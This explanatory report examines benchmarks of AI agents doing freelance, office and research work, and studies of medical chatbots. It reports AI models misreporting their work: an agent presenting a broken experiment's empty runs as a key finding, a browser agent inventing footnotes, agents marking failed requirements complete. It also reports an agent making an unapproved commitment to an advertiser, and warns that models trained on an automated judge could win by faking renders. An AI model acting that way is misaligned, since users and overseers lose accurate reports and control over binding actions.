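### Why the scores are so far apart

The RLI's clients were real, but they play no part in the test. Mazeika and colleagues had the freelancer who did each job supply both the brief and the finished work, so that the brief would contain enough information. The brief could therefore include whatever the freelancer had learned from the client during the job. The researchers told graders to ignore any extras in the finished work that the brief left out. They also excluded kinds of work that depend on talking to the client, and most of the original agents received the instruction "Do not ask any questions."

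The RLI is therefore about as self-contained as GDPval. Only APEX-Agents requires the model to work out which files matter, and its top score fell between those of the other two. If missing information or messy surroundings explained the gap, APEX-Agents should have had the lowest top score.

The RLI contains some real-world constraints, because many results have to match something that already exists, such as a voice recording or a client's apartment. Some agents failed to meet these constraints, for example by drawing a house that changed shape from one view to the next. But such inconsistencies affected only 14.8% of the AI results in the original test. Graders found poor quality in 45.6%, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, with some results in more than one group. Even an invented client would have rejected one typical failure, a video that lasted eight seconds instead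 of eight minutes.

What the models had to produce mattered much more. In the original test they succeeded mainly at sound editing, logos and other images, reports, and charts that only needed code. The RLI has few projects that ask for such reports or charts. Its designers chose work that graders could inspect in a web browser, and Brand and Burnham think this is why it leans towards multimedia. The designers also left out content writing because models could already do many of those projects. If writing had made up a tenth of the benchmark and the best model had passed 60% of it, the February score would have been 9.6% instead of 4%.

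APEX-Agents also leaves out easy work, because it revised its tasks with the help of language models to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. GDPval mostly screened out trivial tasks. Both lower scores therefore come partly from a decision to test what models are bad at. That decision is sensible for a benchmark meant to last, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how much of a job a model can do.

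The scoring rules differ too. A quote with a small mistake can still win on GDPval if the professional's quote is worse, whereas one missed criterion fails an APEX-Agents task. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model tested on both, describes GDPval as rewarding the quality of the finished product and APEX-Agents as rewarding sustained work under strict completion criteria. A strict rule can lower scores considerably. On another benchmark, a set of long computer tasks called OSWorld 2.0, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of tasks but scored 54.8% when partial success counted, Clark reports in *Import AI 464*.

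A score of 100% is also not a realistic ceiling on the RLI, because its scores, unlike METR's, are not corrected for reviewers who also reject human work. A second competent freelancer would surely not match the first on every project, particularly since graders know which version is the reference. If that freelancer passed half the time, an automation rate of 4% would be 8% of human performance. This distortion is real but far too small to close a 70-point gap.

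Brand and Burnham also thought that the length of RLI projects helped to explain the low scores. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published five months later, makes this doubtful, because models passed long projects at least as often as short ones. Models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which may not take a professional long, but they finished some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. Comparing benchmarks also casts doubt on length as an explanation, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval.

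The remaining possible explanation is *under-elicitation*, meaning that the test setup is too weak to bring out what the model can do. The first RLI agents had a default limit of one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. Photoshop does not run on the Linux system they used, so they had to use a less capable free program. Agents in the other scaffold were told to use particular generators for images, speech and video, so their work had those generators' flaws, such as garbled text in videos. GPT-5 scored 1.7% in one scaffold and 0.8% in the other, a difference of two projects. An agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average, while the clients had paid about $600.

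The researchers later installed more software and greatly extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so a weak scaffold cannot explain most of the February result. The other two benchmarks had similar problems. On APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming libraries that the models probably knew better. On GDPval, GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDF files. A general instruction to check its work and look at the pages as images eliminated the squares and raised the rate at which graders preferred its work by five percentage points.

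The 70 points can't be divided exactly among these causes, because any two of the benchmarks differ in more than one respect. Most of the difference seems to come from the type of work and the choice of hard tasks, and strict scoring also seems to have lowered the APEX-Agents result. Real-world constraints explain little of the difference, because all three benchmarks leave most of them out.

That does not make GDPval's 74% a more reliable forecast of how models would perform in an office, as the shortened GDPval prompts and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks showed. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean models could take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

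### A ring, from brief to verdict

One RLI client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (narrow and pointed at both ends) in place of its emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners). The client asked for an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The brief included a reference photograph and a table of the ring's specifications.

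In the July 2026 round of tests, an agent had up to 24 hours for such a project on a Linux computer with more than thirty professional programs, including the 3D programs Blender and FreeCAD. Once a version was ready, a second agent opened the files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work.

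Human graders then see the agent's ring next to the freelancer's. They can rotate the 3D model in a browser, and if the freelancer's version has small flaws, they must overlook similar ones in the agent's. They rate the agent's ring as worse than, as good as, or better than the freelancer's, and give a written reason. A result that no reasonable client would accept gets the lowest rating.

Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but it would not have been accepted as finished work. The Center for AI Safety called its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, rounded and low-effort. Jewellers often put V-shaped prongs over the tips of a marquise stone because the tips chip easily, which may be why the rounded ones looked careless.

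The published summary of the brief does not mention prongs, but a jeweller would not need to be told about them. The requirement is standard in the trade rather than specific to one client, so a better model could learn it without asking. The same requirement would apply to an invented ring only if someone who knew about rings examined the result closely. Someone who had typed the request for fun would probably have looked at the picture of the gold ring and been impressed.

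### From six projects to thirty-eight

Scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) rose slowly at first and then quickly. The index has 240 projects, so its scores are easy to convert into numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
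| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some accounts give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the graders had results for only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Both percentages are consistent with 35 passes.

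The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8% with no mention of missing projects. That matches 38 passes out of 240, so Fable 5 presumably attempted the 22 missing projects later and passed three. The correction is small partly because the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported. The 15.8% is the better figure, though it could still be four to five points higher or lower depending on which projects happened to be selected.

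The test setup changed along with the models between the first and last rows of the table. By July each agent had a full day instead of an hour, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and the second agent as critic. The spending limit was $50 a project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, whose text costs more to generate. Half of the original clients paid $200 or less for the whole job. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results but gives no score for an older model in the new setup, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% is due to Fable 5 itself. Part of the rise may have occurred because the earlier setup did not draw out all that the older models could do, in which case they were more capable than their scores indicated.

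Neither organisation seems to have published a score for a newer model since July. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are stronger on general benchmarks, so the best current rate is probably higher than 15.8%. However, the jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is too recent and too steep to extrapolate from with confidence.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks what will happen to online employment when the automation rate on the RLI reaches 80%. He expects AI systems to gain economically useful abilities faster than people find new things that only they can do, and organisations with very few people to outcompete those that rely on human workers. Progress on the RLI is evidence of how fast AI systems are gaining these abilities. It is weaker evidence about employment, because the benchmark excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that depends on a client or a team. Mazeika and colleagues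 say that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people on the excluded work. The automation rate can also differ from the share of money earned. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 of the benchmark's $143,991, or 1.2%, about half its automation rate.

### An automated judge and a faked render

Paying three people to grade each project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an automated judge instead. The judge, an advanced agent, opened the AI's and the freelancer's files in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the acceptance threshold on four older agents until their combined pass rate was about 3%, close to the 3.3% from human graders. They then used the judge on two newer models not included in the tuning.

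| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One project shows how such mistakes can arise. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it, so that they match the plan. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures.

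A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this. Operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst, so the automated judge shares a weakness with the agents it grades. A polished picture can mislead it, just as a polished web page misleads people.

Some arithmetic shows how badly the judge's threshold carried over. Let *r* be the share of results that human graders accept, *a* the share of those that the judge also accepts, and *f* the share of unacceptable results that it accepts by mistake. Then

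judge's pass rate = a × r + f × (1 − r)

Even if the judge accepted every acceptable result from GPT-5.5 (*a* = 1), it would have to accept 12.4% of the unacceptable ones to reach 17.9%. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is 11.4%. For the four older agents, *f*, the share of unacceptable results accepted, can't have been more than about 3%, or the judge's total would have exceeded 3%. The judge and its threshold were the same for the older and newer agents, so the difference came from the failed work, because a handsome picture with nothing behind it is harder to reject than an eight-second video.

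Despite this, the judge put the models in nearly the right order. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 would be a perfect match, and both new models came out well above the rest. The order stays the same as long as the judge's pass rate rises whenever the human pass rate does. Better models produce more acceptable work, which raises the first term of the formula, and their failures also look more finished, which raises the second. Both effects raise the judge's pass rate, so its mistakes widen the gap between old and new models without reversing their order.

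The ranking is less reliable among models of similar ability. Human graders put Opus 4.8 about two points ahead of GPT-5.5, while the judge scored them less than one point apart. The ranking could also become unreliable if a developer trained a model on such a judge's verdicts, because the model could then raise its score more by faking pictures than by learning to build rooms.

GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts in 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other in 71%. The grader's errors could still favour the models, and an agreement rate does not show whether they do. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

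Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which a model compares the work of different models, with no human work in the comparison. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 leads the second edition with a rating more than 100 points above Fable 5's, so the judging model should prefer its work to Fable 5's at least 64% of the time. Such a rating can help someone choose between two models, but it can't show how either compares with a professional.

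Human graders have limits too. On the RLI they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, and Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether graders on the RLI or GDPval judge work as paying customers would or respond to superficial features. Mazeika and colleagues did re-examine every AI result that RLI graders had accepted, and when two of them reviewed 50 random projects, they found no good AI work that graders had rejected.

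Mazeika and colleagues also report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement is more informative when a substantial share of the work is good enough to argue about, as it was for Fable 5. They expect agreement to fall as AI results improve, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time for each project, which would make the benchmark more expensive.

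## Tasks taken from an organisation's own work

Graders of the RLI and GDPval do not need the ring or the sales quote they are judging, so they have to imagine what a client would accept. An organisation that tests models on its own work does not have to guess, because its staff know what they would publish and what they would send back. Epoch AI, whose researchers reviewed both benchmarks, tested models on its own work three times in 2026.

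### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt in February by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, to get AI agents to do part of his job. He had come to distrust benchmarks as forecasts of automation. Their designers need tests that run quickly and often, so they tend to choose clean tasks with a definite end. Models had matched GDPval's experts soon after its release, yet the effect on the economy was still small. Ho gave up some rigour and judged the results by whether he would use them himself.

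One task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. Visitors to the site can change more than forty parameters and see the effect on growth. Ho gave Claude Code the paper, the published website, descriptions of the graphs and the range of every parameter. The new site worked and looked good, but many of its forecasts were far from those of the real model, and it had no mode for comparing different settings. The agent could have found the wrong forecasts by checking them against the published site.

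Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a newsletter article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He gave it the topic, the survey's questions and results, and older articles as examples of style. The draft left out graphs, links and some of the survey questions, and it gave unsupported reasons for one bad forecast. Ho sent about forty comments in two rounds. The model added the graphs and links but made new mistakes. Despite the time he had spent on briefing and checking, Ho decided he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch.

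The third and dullest task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes Ho about two hours of copying, formatting and attaching images. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

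Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and says some people can get more out of the same tools. He also picked tasks he expected to be difficult. He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for publishing, with roughly even odds on each by early 2029.

### Eleven tasks marked like an employee's work

Epoch expanded Ho's experiment into a set of tests called the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would have. It got one attempt and no help.

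Epoch grades each result with the rubric it would use for an employee's work and scores it by the share of points it meets. Epoch would be content to automate a task on which a model scored 100%. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues count a task as failed even when a model meets 65% of the points, because a person still has to find and fix whatever is wrong. They also warn that this score doesn't mean the task is 65% of the way to being automated, since the points a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could carry out.

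GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows how serious the missing points can be. Astra was testing other language models and had to set a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each model may produce. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a low cap can cut them off before they reach an answer. Astra set the cap too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas an attentive researcher would have raised the cap and run them again.

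Suppose 78 of 100 runs finished, and 60 of those were correct. The score is 60% if the 22 empty runs count as wrong and 77% if they are left out. The error would be worst for models that write the longest reasoning, so it could change which model appears to be best. Fixing the experiment taklittle more than changing a number and running it again. But someone who reads only the write-up will see a plausible result of the kind the experiment was meant to produce, and would have to look at the individual runs to discover that it is false.

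Fable 5.1 failed more visibly when it had to design a chart, even though it received many examples of Epoch's style. It put so much information into one graph that little of it came across. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. A written style guide can settle colours and typefaces, but someone still has to decide what to leave out, and that depends on the point of the particular chart. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement, and better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

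Making a basic chart is a clearly defined task, and Epoch removed it from the tests because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has partly automated this step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what models can't yet do, but it affects how people should read the results. If the chart were a twelfth task with full marks and every task counted equally, Fable's average would rise only from 65% to about 68%. The number of tasks Epoch could hand over would rise from none to one, which matters more to a manager.

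In November, Hong found that none of six newer models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index of capability, above what the earlier trend predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong's verdict is coarse, though, because a model that met 70% of the points would get the same verdict as one that met 95%.

These tests cover few tasks at one employer. If a model fails all 11 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. Epoch's work is also unusual, and a firm that needs a hundred plain charts a week would rate Fable 5.1 much higher. To address this, Ho suggests that people in many other fields run the same kind of test on their own jobs.

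The rubrics can also be criticised as subjective. Another organisation might have liked the crowded chart, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, so a strict reviewer can make any worker look bad. Epoch's staff also have a stake in the result, since they are judging whether a machine can replace them. But they did hand over the basic charts to the model, and the designer's version shows that a person could meet their standard. Any reviewer would also have counted the token budget as a mistake.

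### Two-minute tasks and two-hour tasks

Publishing an article, the task Ho's agents failed, mostly involves operating other people's software. The usual test of this skill was OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a Linux computer that take a person a median of about two minutes. Epoch AI concluded in a review that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 has reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version.

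*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 long ones, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial and using an old reimbursement website. It has to find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and get employee details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the task, and the documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle. The agent then has to review the claim and submit it.

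Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks. Both scores count only tasks done in full, so stricter scoring doesn't explain the drop from 83.5%. A long task gives an agent many more chances to fail, but the drop is smaller than length alone would suggest. If a 1.6-hour task were 48 two-minute tasks in a row, each with an 83.5% chance of success, an agent would finish fewer than one in five thousand of the long tasks.

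XLANG Lab found that the agents rarely failed because they could not click the right button or write code. They lost track of the job as a whole:

- They dropped constraints that the instructions had stated. In the expense claim, that could mean reading a rule in the tutorial and breaking it an hour later.
- They missed information that arrived while they were working, such as the new email.
- They guessed when they should have asked. The test includes a simulated user who can answer questions about missing or conflicting facts, so an agent that guessed often had an alternative.
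- They skipped the final checks, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

Skipping checks or guessing is especially harmful to a user, because the claim looks the same whether the agent resolved the inconsistency or made up an answer.

The tasks are based less closely on real jobs than Epoch's. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work experience. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Two other people then completed each task from start to finish, so the tasks can be done. The materials are mostly real or adapted from real ones, but nobody needed the finished work, such as an expense claim.

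Newer models do better on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores probably include partial credit, since GPT-5.5 completed only about 13% of the tasks in full. If so, they aren't comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

### Partial credit and full completion

OSWorld 2.0 tests the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs determine most of the score, and a model judge determines the small remainder. According to Epoch AI, full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

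The two figures together show how far the failed tasks were from success. A completed task counts as 100%, so

partial score = share completed + (1 − share completed) × average credit on the rest

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so its average credit on the unfinished tasks was about 43%. The typical failure was therefore more serious than a typing error in an otherwise finished claim. On the longest tasks, however, full completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

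The gap is even wider for software assignments. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 assignments on real codebases. The agents started from a short handover note and had to collect requirements from colleagues and workplace records.

| Test | Models | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own tasks, October | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | None acceptable as submitted |
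| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| SWE-CoWork | The two leading models | About 63% | Under 8% |

Partial credit is the better measure for a developer checking whether a new model has improved, because the full-completion rate can stay near zero for a long time while models make real progress. For someone who wants the job done, the value of partly completed work depends on how easily they can find what is missing or wrong. An expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints but has the wrong amount is worse than one the agent left half filled in, because the half-filled form shows what remains to be done.

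An agent's report on its own work does not reliably show what is missing. In Xuan's tests, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. Claude Opus 5.5 asked the right colleague first about an item 93% of the time, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents did not follow up.

Giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start raised their partial scores by about 16 points but left their full completion rates unchanged. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents recovered much of their lost success by asking questions. They had removed facts from tasks that models could already do, whereas these assignments were apparently too hard even with every fact supplied. Faulty tests could also help explain why full completion did not rise. OpenAI's audits found many tests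 that reject good patches, and under an all-or-nothing rule one such test is enough to fail an assignment.

### A whole day at a simulated company

Strict scoring does not always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and runs a project across departments. It has to ask colleagues to do the parts of the project that only they can do, and keep its other work moving as new events arrive. Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A single missed duty or prohibited action fails the whole day.

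Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, the two leading scores could each be off by about 12 or 13 points, but their lead over the other models is far too large to be due to chance. An employer who chose a model ranked just below them would have had much worse results.

Fable 5.2 failed on 17 days, and some of those failures may have been much more serious than others. A missed duty can often be done the next day, but a prohibited action, such as sending an email to a customer, may be impossible to undo no matter how much time is spent on repairs.

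*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure with 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations. In one, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast pushes a local show out of its slot, so an advertiser loses its airtime. The agent may not offer a replacement until the sales manager agrees in writing, a rule it could have found in the advertiser's contract. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told the right departments, but in two of its three attempts it also offered the advertiser a new slot without approval. In one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received it.

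Agents passed 92.8% of the technically difficult checks and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. When models reasoned for longer, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single attempt. In three attempts, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been 97% and 32%, so the agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. An employer could therefore learn which kinds of work not to give it.

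Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better, since people also promise things they shouldn't. The comparison is unfair to both sides. The professionals were new to the simulated company, while a real programming director would already know that the sales manager has to agree. But the researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and did not similarly select tasks that people fail.

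Simulated offices still simplify real ones. According to Barres et al., the simulated colleagues in ORGWorld speak lines written in advance, so they can't argue or change their minds. The files are also a problem, because a designer who builds a company around a task tends to include what the task needs. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measured this effect with historical data donated by a pharmaceutical company. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when given files that experts had picked for each task, and 68.0% when given everything an employee in that position could see. Swapping one expert's selection for another's changed the rate by 6.6 points on average. Simulated offices with hand-picked files therefore probably overstate the models' performance by several points, and small differences between two such benchmarks may be due to who built them.

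Nine points cannot explain why Fable 5.2 passed most of the days in ORGWorld but met the employee standard on none of Epoch's tasks. The kind of work is a more likely reason. ORGWorld's duties have to be well defined so that a program can check whether an agent approved a request in time and followed the handbook, and models are good at well-defined work. No program can determine whether a chart makes its point or whether an experiment was worth running. Ho's complaint about benchmarks applies even to one as elaborate as a simulated company. A manager could reasonably trust Fable 5.2 to handle a day's requests before trusting it to write the report on what those requests show.

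## Medical advice on written cases and in conversation with people

In the simulated workplaces, a colleague who had a missing fact knew what it was. Patients may not know which facts matter, so doctors interview them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that doctors can reach 75% to 80% of diagnoses from what the patient says alone.

Most medical tests of language models leave out the patient interview. They use written cases, in which a doctor has already selected the relevant details, such as the patient's age, a headache, when it began and a stiff neck. Models do well on these self-contained tasks. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test at the hospital group Mass General Brigham of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90%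 of the time. But at the start of a case, when little information was available, all of them failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses.

### The same ten cases, with a person in between

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested models that had to get the details of a case from a member of the public. Three doctors wrote ten cases, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, the patient should choose. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and their combined lists became the answer key.

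In autumn 2024 the researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two cases to imagine as their own. One group talked to GPT-4o, one to Llama 3 and one to Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

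| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who had a model, which puts the control group's success rate at a little under half. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

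Some of the drop in the table may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for every relevant condition probably names more. The scores for choice of care don't have this problem, since everyone picked one of five options, and they dropped by about 12 points rather than 60.

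Some people never gave the model all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left some of it out. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

Models also misread users' messages. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

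The larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. People's final answers included one only about half as often as the conversations did. Models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were right, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A person without medical training has little to go on except how sure the model sounds, and one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

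The participants were acting out a written case, not describing their own illness. This made the task easier than real life in one respect, because every relevant symptom was on the page, among some irrelevant details. It was harder in other respects, because a sick person can answer questions the case's author didn't foresee, such as whether the pain gets worse when they bend over, and has a stronger reason to pay attention than a £2.25 fee. Fear might make a real patient more careful or less clear. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

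The three models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether the people using them would do any better. Written tests of newer systems don't settle this, partly because they can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for health questions in January 2026 underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognised a stroke, but advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to be seen within a day or two. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often a model appears to fail.

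### Simulated patients

Testing with 1,298 people is slow, so researchers often have another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment this way, with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' scores. The models had scored almost the same on choice of care when given the full cases, so the simulation did not reproduce the drop in that score seen with real participants.

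The simulation also did not reliably predict which cases would cause trouble. Success with simulated patients was unrelated to success with real people in naming conditions, and only weakly related in choosing care. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did, while real people given the same case disagreed with each other. Exam scores were also a poor predictor. The models answered 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several instances a model scored above 80% on a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the case right.

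Simulated users also differ from real users in tasks outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more generously.

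Scores on OSWorld 2.0 and ORGWorld therefore probably overstate how well agents would do in an office where colleagues forget to mention things, though measuring by how much would require running the tests with real colleagues. Simulated users remain a cheap and repeatable way to compare many models, but a good score with one simulator shows only that the agent can deal with that simulator.

### Letting the model ask the questions

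If patients leave things out, the model can interview them. Breda and colleagues at Google tested this on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described how they felt to one of five versions of an agent, assigned at random. The basic version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, was instructed only to keep to health topics, so users led the conversation as they would with an ordinary chatbot. The other four collected more information before settling on an answer. Two of them worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

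All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by 27.6% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the agent's five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician. Versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and versions that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling a model to ask questions before answering therefore seems to recover much of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out. It also guards against answering too early, which hurts models' performance when requirements arrive in pieces.

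Only 1,228 of the users reported a diagnosis, and some of them may have had it before they opened the app, which would make their symptoms easier to describe. For 517 of these conversations, doctors also read the transcripts and listed likely diagnoses, and the agent's lists were more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). But the doctors were working from what was, for them, a written case, and could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

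The study measured whether the right diagnosis was among the model's five suggestions, but not whether users picked it out or went to the right place for care, the steps where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss.

### A tool that reads the notes

GPT-4o failed to help the participants in Bean and colleagues' study, but it has done better in clinics in Kenya. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit.

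The first version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes part of the patient's record and moves on. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open or ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

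Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much adjustment this took. When the check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Alerts about incomplete medical histories came so often that Penda relaxed the standard. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was useless, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

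In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits, and a panel of 108 doctors, who did not know that a tool was under study, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool averted one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9, which implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

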